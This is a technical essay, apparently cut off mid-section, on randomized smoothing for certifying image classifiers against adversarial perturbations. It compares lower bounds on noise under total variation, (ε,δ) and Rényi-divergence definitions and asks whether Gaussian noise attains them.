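# Lower bounds on noise in randomized smoothing: whether any mechanism attains them, and what experiments can show

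## How added noise certifies a classifier, and how the noise is measured

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small changes to its input. It adds random noise to an image many times, labels each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter that answer. Because the classifier has to work on noisy images, it makes more errors as the noise grows. Several groups have therefore proved lower bounds on how large the noise must be to give a certain amount of stability. Whether some noise distribution attains those bounds is a separate question, and the proofs do not settle it in one important case.

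An adversarial perturbation is a change to a correctly classified image that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the network return another label. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Researchers have proposed many heuristic defenses, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still describes modern classifiers as sensitive to small perturbations. A failed attack proves little about robustness, because the search may have missed a better perturbation (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). A sound certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the label, though an input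 without a certificate may also be stable.

"Size" here means an ℓp norm, which for a perturbation v with coordinates v₁, …, v_d is (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p). The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. An image has one coordinate per pixel and colour channel, so the dimension d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10's small images and 150,528 for ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Each coordinate usually runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 could change one coordinate by the full 255 brightness levels, a hundred coordinates by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8.

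### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function from images to labels and in practice is a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns, at an input x, the label that f is most likely to give to x + z, where z is random noise. In the standard version z is Gaussian: each coordinate receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for this construction, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best possible ℓ2 guarantee for Gaussian noise. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the leading label A, and p_B the probability of the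 runner-up B. The label of g stays the same for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9), about 1.28, is the point with 90% of the distribution to its left. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so users of the method estimate it from random samples and put a lower confidence bound into the formula.

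For fixed vote shares, R grows in proportion to σ, but heavier noise also lowers p_A. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got their best result at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of clean images, and on 49% it was both right and certified at that radius. At radius 3.0 the best setting was σ = 1.0, and the two figures fell to 44% and 12%. Because of this tradeoff, researchers want to know how little noise is enough.

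### Why the guarantee holds for every base classifier

The formula for R depends on the network only through two vote shares. This follows from how the formula is derived, and the lower bounds use the same reasoning.

Suppose there are only two labels, and we know only that p_A = 0.9 at x. Moving x by v shifts the cloud of noise but doesn't change which images f labels A. We therefore need the smallest probability that the shifted cloud can give to a set that has probability 0.9 under the original cloud. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, the worst set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to v. The shifted cloud gives that half-space probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖v‖₂/σ). With σ = 0.5, a shift of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the vote, and a shift of length 0.64 leaves it with at least 50%,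 which is where the certificate stops.

The minimum is taken over all sets, so it covers every network. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, write the same comparison as a two-sided inequality that holds for every measurable event. The radius R is also tight, since for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed label changes. A particular network may well be stable beyond R, but the vote shares alone cannot prove it.

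The problem now depends only on the mechanism, which is the random map M(x) = x + z, and on the overlap between the distributions of M(x) and M(x + v). The classifier no longer matters because anything a network does to the noisy image is post-processing, which cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain the certificate this way. Nearby inputs have heavily overlapping noise, which limits how far a vote share can move, whatever the model. A lower bound on noise reverses this argument. If a mechanism is to protect every classifier, its noise must overlap strongly with each shifted copy of itself, so the noise cannot be concentrated in too small a region.

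### Three ways to state the overlap

Different authors measure this overlap differently, and the answer to whether a mechanism attains a lower bound changes with the measure.

**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For Gaussian noise and a copy shifted by v, it equals 2Φ(‖v‖₂/2σ) − 1. If the distance is at most δ, each vote share changes by at most δ, so A keeps its lead whenever p_A − p_B exceeds 2δ.

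Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a near-converse. Suppose a noise distribution guarantees that, for every base classifier, including randomized ones, the top label stays the same under every permitted shift whenever its vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than δ. Then the total variation distance between the noise and each permitted shift of it is at most δ. To see why, take any event S that has probability q + t under the original noise and q under the shifted noise, and a two-label classifier that answers A with probability 1 − q/2 inside S and (1 − q)/2 outside it. A leads by exactly t at the original input and ties at the shifted input. Slightly lowering the probability of answering A makes A lose at the shifted input while keeping its original lead close to t, so the guarantee would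 fail if t exceeded δ.

**(ε, δ) robustness** comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's record can affect a published statistic. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-robust at radius r if, for all inputs x and x′ within distance r and every event S,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

Applying this inequality to A and to its rival B bounds their shares of the vote after the perturbation. A still has at least (p_A − δ)/e^ε, and B has at most e^ε·p_B + δ. So A stays ahead, and the label is unchanged, if p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ. Here δ is slack in the inequality, not a probability that the certificate fails. Setting ε = 0 gives the total variation condition, p_A − p_B > 2δ.

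**D_MR robustness** uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by an order α greater than 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_{y∼Q}[(P(y)/Q(y))^α].

As α rises, the value depends more and more on the places where P is much larger than Q. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence that can change the top label:

L_α = −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2·[(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α))).

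Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, call a mechanism D_MR-robust at radius r with parameter ε if D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ αε for every order α > 1 and all x, x′ within distance r. The label then stays the same as long as ε is below the largest value of L_α/α over all orders α.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, had already introduced this condition for databases under the name zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise and a shift of length r, the divergence is exactly αr²/(2σ²), so the condition holds with equality at every order α when ε = r²/(2σ²). Bun and Steinke remark that the definition "seems tailored to the Gaussian mechanism", so when Gaussian noise scores well under it, the choice of definition may be partly responsible.

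The ε in D_MR-robustness and the ε in (ε, δ)-robustness are different quantities. A mechanism that is D_MR-robust with parameter ε is also (ε + 2√(ε·log(1/δ)), δ)-robust for every δ > 0, but the converse fails when δ is positive. For example, shifting uniform noise on [−1, 1] by 0.1 gives a total variation distance of only 0.05 but an infinite Rényi divergence, because part of the original interval lies outside the shifted one. The choice of condition can also affect how many records a task needs. Bun and Steinke show that publishing an accurate histogram over k categories needs on the order of √(log k) records under their condition, while under (ε, δ) privacy the number need not depend on k.

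Applied to the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the definitions give these ℓ2 radii for one and the same Gaussian-smoothed classifier:

| Route to the certificate | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| (ε, δ) robustness, with the best ε and δ in the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.20 |
| D_MR robustness | 0.52 |
| Total variation distance | 0.52 |
| Worst-case set, as in Cohen and colleagues | 0.64 |

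The top row uses the formula r = σε/√(2·log(1.25/δ)), which is a loose estimate of what Gaussian noise achieves. Only the proof changes between the four rows, and the classifier is equally stable in all of them.

### Two measures of noise, and a change of norm

Stating a lower bound also requires a measure of how large the noise z is. Zheng and colleagues use E‖z‖∞, the expected size of the noise's largest coordinate, on the grounds that networks tend to lose accuracy as the noise in their inputs grows. Blum and colleagues use the expected squared length, E‖z‖₂².

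For Gaussian noise, the expected squared length is dσ². With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, this is 37,632, so a typical noise vector has length about 194, whereas certified radii are one or two. The expected largest coordinate is of order σ√(log d), because the largest of d independent draws grows slowly with d.

So the choice of magnitude can create or hide a gap. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has the same expected squared length, dσ², as noise that sets each coordinate to +σ or −σ by a coin toss. But the largest coordinate of the coin-toss noise, in absolute value, is always σ, while that of the Gaussian noise tends to grow with d. Two kinds of noise can therefore differ by a factor of √(log d) in E‖z‖∞ and still have the same E‖z‖₂². Coin-toss noise would be useless for smoothing, though, because after a small shift its distribution no longer overlaps the original.

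The norm of the perturbation matters far more. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of r can change every coordinate by r at once, which gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length r√d. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r therefore has radius r√d. (For any p of 2 or more, the ℓp ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r·d^(1/2−1/p).) Dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √d thus gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. The radius of 0.64 becomes about 0.0116 on CIFAR-10, or three brightness levels out of 255, and about 0.0016 on ImageNet, less than half a level. Keeping the ℓ∞ radius fixed this way as d grows requires σ to grow like √d.

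### What it means to attain a bound

Most statements about noise and the dimension d use asymptotic notation, which keeps the rate of growth and drops constant factors. A quantity is O(h(d)) if it stays below some fixed multiple of h(d) for all large d, Ω(h(d)) if it stays above some fixed positive multiple for all large d, and Θ(h(d)) if both hold. The multiples can be 2 or 2,000, as long as they don't depend on d.

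A mechanism can attain a lower bound in three senses. It attains the bound exactly if its noise equals the bound, constants included. It attains the bound up to a constant factor if the ratio of its noise to the bound stays below one fixed number for every dimension d, and up to a logarithm if that ratio grows no faster than a power of log d. A bound stated only as Ω of some expression has no constant to match, so exact attainment isn't defined until someone works the constant out.

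Over the range of ordinary image sizes, a constant factor is hard to distinguish from a factor of √(log d). The latter is 2.83 for CIFAR-10 and 3.45 for ImageNet, a rise of 22% while the dimension d rises 49-fold. A mechanism that attained a bound up to a constant factor of 10 would use more noise on both datasets than one that exceeded the bound by a factor of exactly √(log d). The two differ in what happens as d increases without limit, because only the first mechanism's noise stays within a constant factor of the bound.

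Zheng and colleagues proved lower bounds on E‖z‖∞ for D_MR robustness, one for ℓ2 perturbations and one for ℓ∞, and found that Gaussian noise exceeds each by a factor of at most order √(log d). They judged this gap small enough to call Gaussian noise an appropriate choice. They did not establish whether a better distribution could close the gap or a sharper proof would raise the bounds. When discussing their experiments, they wrote that they were "still not sure" whether any mechanism could achieve the bounds, so they called the bounds "not verifiable by experiments".

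## The Rényi-divergence bounds and the gap they leave

Both of the 2020 bounds concern additive noise, M(x) = x + z. If such a mechanism is D_MR-robust with parameter ε at ℓ2 radius r, then E‖z‖∞, the expected size of the noise's largest coordinate, must be Ω(r/√ε). For ℓ∞ perturbations of size r, the minimum rises to Ω(r√d/√ε). Zheng and colleagues extend the same proof to every ℓp norm with p of 2 or more, where the minimum is Ω(r·d^(1/2−1/p)/√ε). In all three cases, doubling the radius or dividing ε by four doubles the required noise.

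In the main text, the theorems require both ε and E‖z‖∞ to stay below fixed constants. The appendix also requires d to be at most a constant multiple of r² for the ℓ2 bound, and r to be at least a constant for the ℓ∞ bound. Taken literally, the ℓ2 condition excludes every realistic image problem. With pixels running from 0 to 1, it requires a radius comparable to √d, which is the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. It also conflicts with the theorem's conclusion, because an r of order √d forces E‖z‖∞ to grow with d, so no constant can bound it.

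A sound proof should need neither condition, because the statement doesn't depend on the units. Measuring brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies r and z by 255 and leaves ε unchanged, so a bound that holds for large radii holds for small ones too.

### From a robust mechanism to a private average

The proof borrows a known limit on how accurately anyone can publish averages while protecting the people behind them. Suppose n people each answer d yes-or-no questions, and a mechanism publishes an estimate of the share of yes answers to each. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that if the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and its average error per question is at most α, with α no larger than 1/10, then

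n ≥ Ω(√(d·log(1/δ))/(αε)).

Their argument uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers first used to watermark digital content. A code consists of a random table of answers and a tracing procedure. Given reasonably accurate averages of the answers, the procedure can identify at least one person in the table, and it almost never identifies someone whose record was left out. Under differential privacy, leaving out one record hardly changes the published averages. The procedure would therefore still identify that person after their record was removed, which contradicts the requirement that it almost never do so.

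To connect this to smoothing, Zheng and colleagues treat an image with only two brightness levels as one person's d answers. With n = 1, the average of the records is the record itself. A noisy image is then a private estimate of an average, and its worst error is ‖z‖∞. The appendix proof of the ℓ2 bound has five steps:

1. Consider only inputs in the small cube [0, r/(2√d)]^d. A mechanism with little noise on all of R^d has little noise on the cube, so a minimum proved for the cube carries over to R^d.

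2. Clip the output, moving any coordinate outside the cube to the nearest face. The true x lies inside, so clipping cannot increase the error. It is also post-processing, so it cannot weaken the robustness.

3. Look at the 2^d corners. No two of them are more than r apart, so the mechanism is robust between every pair. It is therefore (ε + 2√(ε·log(1/δ)), δ)-differentially private for a database of one record.

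4. Rescale the cube to side 1 and apply the theorem of Steinke and Ullman with n = 1. The factor √(log(1/δ)) appears in both the numerator and the new privacy parameter, and it cancels up to a constant. What remains is 1 ≥ Ω(√d/(α√ε)), or α ≥ Ω(√(d/ε)).

5. Return to the original units by multiplying by r/(2√d). This gives Ω(r/√ε).

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the cube can have side r/2 for any d. Step 5 then multiplies by r/2 instead, and the factor √d remains.

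### Why one record is not enough

Step 4 is wrong. After clipping, both x and the output lie in a cube of side 1, so the error cannot exceed 1 and its minimum cannot grow like √(d/ε). A counterexample is the mechanism that ignores its input and always returns the centre of the cube, a uniform mid-grey. Its output has the same distribution for every input, so all the Rényi divergences are zero and it is perfectly robust. Its error is 1/2, or r/(4√d) in the original units, which is far below r/√ε for large d.

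Steinke and Ullman's theorem doesn't cover this case. It caps the error at 1/10, and its detailed version requires a sufficiently large n. A one-record argument can at best show that the error exceeds a tenth of the cube's side, which yields a minimum of order r/√d, too small by a factor of √(d/ε).

The two bounds are still true, and we can prove them with the same idea by using a database with more records. Suppose n people give d answers each, and h is the vector of averages. We run the mechanism on s·h, with the stretching factor s = rn/√d, and divide the output by s. Changing one person's answers moves h by at most √d/n in ℓ2 norm, so it moves s·h by at most r. This gives an estimate of h that satisfies the D_MR condition for databases, and its expected largest error in any coordinate is E‖z‖∞/s.

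Bun and Steinke derive a lower bound on n under this condition. They give all n people the same random string of d yes-or-no answers. Replacing that string with another changes all n records, and they show that the divergence then grows with the square of the number of records changed, to at most n²εα at order α. The output therefore carries at most n²ε nats of information about the string (a bit is about 0.69 nats). An accurate estimate would reveal most of the d bits, so accuracy requires n to be at least of order √(d/ε).

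If n is just below that threshold, the estimate must be inaccurate, so E‖z‖∞/s exceeds a constant and E‖z‖∞ is at least of order rn/√d = r/√ε. For ℓ∞ perturbations the permitted stretch is s = rn, and the same calculation gives r√d/√ε. The only remaining condition is that ε must be small compared with d.

This version also gives an explicit constant. If the expected worst error is at most 1/3, then rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 recovers the whole string with probability at least 1/3, so the output carries about (d·ln 2)/3 nats of information about the string. Setting this equal to n²ε gives, for large d, a lower bound on E‖z‖∞ of about 0.16·r/√ε in the ℓ2 case and 0.16·r√d/√ε in the ℓ∞ case. The mid-grey mechanism is no longer a counterexample. In the ℓ2 case the stretched cube has side 0.48·r/√ε, so always answering with its centre gives an error of 0.24·r/√ε, which is above the lower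 bound.

### How much noise the Gaussian mechanism needs

Gaussian noise meets the D_MR condition with ε = r²/(2σ²), so the smallest standard deviation that works at ℓ2 radius r is σ = r/√(2ε). The remaining quantity is the size of the largest of d Gaussian coordinates.

The chance that one coordinate exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Among d coordinates, the expected number beyond t is therefore at most 2d·exp(−t²/(2σ²)), which falls below 1 at t = σ√(2 ln(2d)). Because the coordinates are independent, the largest one does come close to this level, and for large d its expected size is approximately σ√(2 ln d). Substituting σ = r/√(2ε) gives

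E‖z‖∞ ≈ r√(ln d)/√ε.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, σ must be √d times larger, so the noise becomes r√(d·ln d)/√ε. In both cases the Gaussian mechanism exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(log d). Zheng and colleagues find the same factor for every p ≥ 2. If E‖z‖∞ is fixed at α, the lower bound limits every mechanism to an ℓ2 radius of O(α√ε), and Gaussian noise achieves O(α√ε/√(log d)).

The logarithm comes from comparing a bound on the average error with the largest coordinate of Gaussian noise. Steinke and Ullman proved their limit for the average error over the d questions, and it applies to the worst error only because the worst is at least as large as the average. The information argument also works for the average error, so the average coordinate E|zᵢ| must be at least of order r/√ε. For Gaussian noise, E|zᵢ| is about 0.80σ, or 0.56·r/√ε in the ℓ2 case, so its average coordinate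 attains the bound up to a constant factor. Only its largest coordinate exceeds the bound by a factor that grows with d, and the proof uses nothing specific to the largest coordinate.

A stronger bound on the largest coordinate could close the gap, as could a robust noise distribution whose largest coordinate stays within a constant factor of its average one. Such a distribution would need dependent coordinates or lighter tails than the Gaussian's. Steinke and Ullman remark that adding independent noise to each answer is suboptimal for worst-case error under the privacy conditions they study. Their remark doesn't settle the question for D_MR robustness, which is stricter than (ε, δ) robustness with a positive δ.

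### Noise shaped like the ℓ∞ ball

Gaussian noise has a density that depends only on Euclidean length, which suits ℓ2 perturbations. Zheng and colleagues conjectured that a density depending only on the largest coordinate might likewise suit ℓ∞ perturbations. They tested what they call the exponential mechanism, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/σ).

Its robustness is easy to prove. If x and x′ differ by at most r in every coordinate, the triangle inequality limits the ratio of the two densities to e^(r/σ) at every point. By a lemma of Bun and Steinke, the Rényi divergence is then at most αr²/(2σ²) at each order α. This is the formula for Gaussian noise with ℓ2 perturbations, so σ = r/√(2ε) is again enough. For small ε, this is also nearly the smallest σ that works, because adding r to every pixel raises or lowers the largest absolute coordinate by r about equally often, so the density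 ratio is usually close to one of its two extremes.

But σ here is a scale parameter, not the standard deviation of a pixel. The noise can be drawn by picking a random half-width R from a Gamma distribution with mean (d + 1)σ, then drawing each coordinate uniformly between −R and R. Given R, the largest absolute value among the d coordinates has expectation R·d/(d + 1), so E‖z‖∞ = dσ. To reach an ℓ∞ radius of r, the mechanism therefore needs E‖z‖∞ = dr/√(2ε), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √d.

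The table gives E‖z‖∞ as a multiple of r/√ε. It uses the 0.16 from the corrected proof and numerical values for the Gaussian maximum, which are about 3.7σ for CIFAR-10 and 4.6σ for ImageNet.

| Perturbation and noise | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, proved minimum | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ℓ2, Gaussian | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ℓ∞, proved minimum | 8.9 | 62 |
| ℓ∞, Gaussian | 146 | 1,270 |
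| ℓ∞, exponential | 2,170 | 106,000 |

Measured by the largest coordinate, the exponential mechanism needs about 15 times as much noise as the Gaussian on CIFAR-10 and 84 times as much on ImageNet. Measured by the standard deviation of a single pixel, it needs √(d/3) times as much, which is 32 times on CIFAR-10 and 224 times on ImageNet. Both comparisons are between known mechanisms, so they don't depend on any lower bound.

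Steinke and Ullman had used this distribution for a different purpose. Under pure differential privacy, the version with δ = 0, publishing d averages requires on the order of d/(αε) records. With this noise, that many records are enough even when accuracy is measured by the largest of the d errors, whereas independent Laplace noise needs a factor of log d more. Pure privacy limits the density ratio at every point, but D_MR robustness allows noise whose ratio is large only at points that rarely occur, as Gaussian noise's is.

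### Whether the gap is small

The judgement that Gaussian noise is "appropriate" rests on √(ln d) being small, at 2.83 for CIFAR-10 and 3.45 for ImageNet. The corresponding factor for the exponential mechanism, which Zheng and colleagues reject, is √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

To leading order, Gaussian noise needs √(ln d) times r/√ε, so the figures 2.83 and 3.45 are approximately its noise in units of r/√ε. They would be its ratios to the lower bound only if the constant hidden in Ω(r/√ε) were 1, and Zheng and colleagues don't calculate that constant. With the 0.16 from the corrected proof, the ratio of Gaussian noise to the proved minimum is about 16 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. A sharper proof might reduce these ratios considerably, but the current theory does not exclude a mechanism with a tenth of the Gaussian's noise on images of either size. The asymptotic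 result is sound, since the ratio grows no faster than √(log d), but it provides little information about the size of the gap at any particular d.

"Appropriate" is also a relative judgement. For vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the largest usable ε is about 0.53. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the Gaussian mechanism then needs a standard deviation per pixel of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An ImageNet classifier would have to give the right label 90% of the time on images with that much noise. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that for p above 2 randomized smoothing is "not appropriate to high dimensional data". Both of their judgements can be right, because a mechanism may be close to the best available and still be of little use.

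Using E‖z‖∞ to measure how much noise harms accuracy is a further assumption. It is reasonable for comparing one noise distribution at different scales, but much less so for comparing distributions of different shapes. On CIFAR-10, for example, independent uniform noise between −3.7σ and 3.7σ has about the same E‖z‖∞ as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. But the uniform noise has a standard deviation of 2.1σ at each pixel, and a network would probably classify those images much less accurately. A mechanism could therefore close the logarithmic gap by trimming the rare large coordinates and still make the classifier less accurate than Gaussian noise does.

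Other papers set up the comparison differently. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2020) treats the choice of smoothing distribution as a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) derives the best noise shapes under another definition of "optimal".

Zheng and colleagues also expect their assessment to carry over to other ways of certifying robustness, since D_MR robustness implies (ε, δ) robustness. This implication does mean that the amount of Gaussian noise that suffices for D_MR robustness also suffices for the corresponding (ε, δ) guarantee. But the lower bounds don't transfer, because (ε, δ) robustness doesn't imply D_MR robustness. For example, the D_MR bounds don't limit how little uniform noise an (ε, δ) certificate might need.

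## Other impossibility proofs, and how close Gaussian noise comes to them

In 2020 and 2021 four other groups proved limits on randomized smoothing without using Rényi divergence. Their definitions of robustness and measures of noise differ. In each case Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of the limit when the vote shares are fixed, so the factor of √(log d) that Zheng and colleagues left doesn't appear.

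All four results involve the length L = r·d^(1/2−1/p), which for p ≥ 2 is the largest Euclidean norm a perturbation can have when its ℓp norm is at most r. This is r for ℓ2 and r√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so its guarantee depends on the perturbation only through L.

### Noise must spread out in every direction

Blum and colleagues start from the fact that a guarantee for every base classifier forces the total variation distance between the noise and each permitted shift of it to be at most δ. For every p of 2 or more, they then prove

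E‖z‖₂² ≥ r²d^(2−2/p)(1−δ)/(800δ²).

The right-hand side is dL²(1−δ)/(800δ²), so the average squared noise per pixel must be at least L²(1−δ)/(800δ²). The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. The noise need not be symmetric or have a density, and its coordinates may depend on one another.

The proof begins with noise on a line. If shifting the noise by r changes no event's probability by more than δ, then no interval of length r contains more than δ of the probability. To prove this, we divide the line into tiles of length r, with the interval as one of them, and consider the event that the noise lands in any tile with a higher probability than the tile before it. The shifted noise gives each of these tiles the probability that the original noise gave to the tile before it. The shift therefore changes the event's probability by the sum of the increases from tile to tile, so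 this sum is at most δ. Tiles far from the origin have probability close to zero, and any other tile's probability can exceed theirs by at most the sum of the increases, so no tile contains more than δ.

If δ is 0.1, for example, the noise must occupy at least ten tiles. In general, it must extend over a length of at least r/δ. Blum and colleagues use this to show that the noise's average size, E|z|, is at least r(1−δ)²/(8δ). A separate argument from Chebyshev's inequality gives a stronger bound when δ is close to 1, and the two arguments together give E z² ≥ r²(1−δ)/(200δ²).

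The one-dimensional result extends to d dimensions by projecting the noise onto any permitted perturbation v. Projection is post-processing, so the result applies to the component along v with a shift of length ‖v‖₂, and the mean squared noise in that direction is at least ‖v‖₂²(1−δ)/(200δ²). By Pythagoras's theorem, the mean squared noise along mutually perpendicular directions sums to at most E‖z‖₂².

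For ℓ2 perturbations, any set of axes works. For ℓ∞, the pixel axes are a poor choice because a permitted step along one has length only r. The longest steps go to the corners of the cube, so the proof needs many perpendicular vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. In two dimensions, (1, 1) and (1, −1) work. Replacing each vector v with (v, v) and (v, −v) doubles the dimension, and repeating this gives a full set whenever d is a power of two. For other values of d, Blum and colleagues use the largest power of two below d and ignore the remaining coordinates. This weakens the bound by at most a factor of 4, which is why 200 becomes 800.

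A few very noisy pixels could in principle satisfy a bound on the total. Blum and colleagues rule this out by removing the noisiest coordinate and applying the theorem to the rest, which still satisfy the total variation condition. Repeating this step shows that 99% of the coordinates must have a mean square of order L²(1−δ)/δ². The constant gets worse as coordinates are removed, and in the ℓ∞ case the guarantee for the last pixel in that 99% is about a hundred times weaker than for the average pixel.

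When the coordinates are independent and p exceeds 2, they also prove a lower bound on the tail of each coordinate's distribution at some distance from zero, and that distance can grow with d. They conclude that each distribution must be heavy-tailed, but the bound requires only that the noise be wide. Gaussian noise with σ of order L satisfies it, although its tails are light.

### How much of the gap is real

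For Gaussian noise the largest total variation distance is 2Φ(L/2σ) − 1, which is never more than L/(σ√(2π)). Setting σ = L/(δ√(2π)) is therefore enough, and the expected squared length is then

dσ² = r²d^(2−2/p)/(2πδ²).

Dividing by the lower bound gives 800/(2π(1−δ)), or about 127/(1−δ). A total variation distance δ of 1/2 or more can't certify any vote, because no lead exceeds 1. For smaller δ, the factor lies between 127 and 255. It doesn't depend on d, r or p, so the Gaussian mechanism attains the bound up to a constant factor by this measure of noise.

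In an appendix, Blum and colleagues made the same comparison with a looser estimate of the Gaussian's total variation distance, which gives a factor of 16,200/(1−δ). They called their variance bounds "nearly tight" there, but in the conclusion of the preprint they left open whether the bounds could be improved or shown to be tight. The journal version, published in September 2020, keeps their theorem and its constant of 800 unchanged. Their appendix already settles the rate of growth with d, so only the constant was in doubt.

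With a constant of 800, the theorem can't rule out a mechanism far better than Gaussian noise on images the size of ImageNet's. For an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and δ = 0.4, the limit for a vote of 90% to 10%, the theorem requires a root-mean-square noise of 0.21 per pixel, while Gaussian noise needs σ = 2.9. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier works with σ = 0.25, so noise of 0.21 would be tolerable.

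Blum and colleagues say that they did not try to optimize their constants, and a short change to the one-dimensional step recovers most of the loss. Add to z an independent amount u, drawn uniformly between −r/2 and r/2. The density of z + u at any point is the probability that z falls in an interval of length r, divided by r, so it never exceeds δ/r. Among distributions with that ceiling on their density, the one with the smallest mean square is uniform on an interval of length r/δ centred at zero, with mean square r²/(12δ²). Subtracting the r²/12 that u contributed leaves

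E z² ≥ r²(1−δ²)/(12δ²).

This replaces the constant 200 with 12. Rounding d down to a power of two is also unnecessary for the usual image sizes, because full sets of perpendicular ±1 vectors exist for both d = 3,072 and d = 150,528. For those sizes, and for ℓ2 perturbations in any dimension, the bound becomes E‖z‖₂² ≥ dL²(1−δ²)/(12δ²). For Gaussian noise, E‖z‖₂² is at most 1.9/(1−δ²) times this bound.

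In the ImageNet example, the minimum rises from 0.21 to 2.0 per pixel, compared with 2.9 for the Gaussian. So no additive noise can keep the total variation distance to 0.4 at that radius unless its typical size is about twice the distance from black to white. This means no distribution can do much better than the Gaussian, at least when noise is measured by squared length.

For ℓ2 perturbations, the remaining factor also vanishes as d grows. Rotating a noise distribution preserves its expected squared length and the largest total variation distance over shifts of length r. Averaging over all rotations can't increase that distance, so it is enough to consider noise that favours no direction. In high dimension, one coordinate of such noise is close to a Gaussian whose standard deviation, ‖z‖₂/√d, may vary from draw to draw. The probability that the coordinate lands within r/2 of zero must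 average at most δ, and for δ below about 0.77, a fixed standard deviation achieves that with the smallest mean square. Gaussian noise therefore attains the minimum exactly in the limit of large d. The argument fails for ℓ∞ because a rotation can move a corner of the cube out of the permitted set, and a factor of up to 1.9/(1−δ²) remains unexplained at the two image sizes.

These factors compare noise at equal total variation distance. They would be larger if δ stood for the lead in votes, because converting leads into distances and back loses a factor of 2. To protect leads above a small δ, Gaussian noise needs a distance of about δ/2, and so four times the squared length. The discrepancy comes largely from the test classifier used in the proof. For noise symmetric about zero, a better classifier shows that the distance must be at most δ/(2−δ), which is close to δ/2 when δ is small.

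Changing the measure of noise has a larger effect. Blum and colleagues also prove that E‖z‖₂ is at least √d·L(1−δ)/(24δ). Since ‖z‖∞ is never smaller than ‖z‖₂/√d, E‖z‖∞ is at least L(1−δ)/(24δ). For Gaussian noise, E‖z‖∞ is about 0.56·L√(ln d)/δ, so it again exceeds the bound by a factor that grows as √(log d), although this comparison does not use Rényi divergence.

### Independent noise and the sum of the pixels

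In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) ask how large a radius can be certified when the vote shares are fixed. Their main theorem concerns noise whose coordinates are drawn independently from one continuous, symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ.

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixels. An adversary who adds t to every pixel raises the sum by dt. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because the independent noise terms partly cancel. A change of order σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to move the sum outside its usual range, whatever the distribution of the noise in each pixel.

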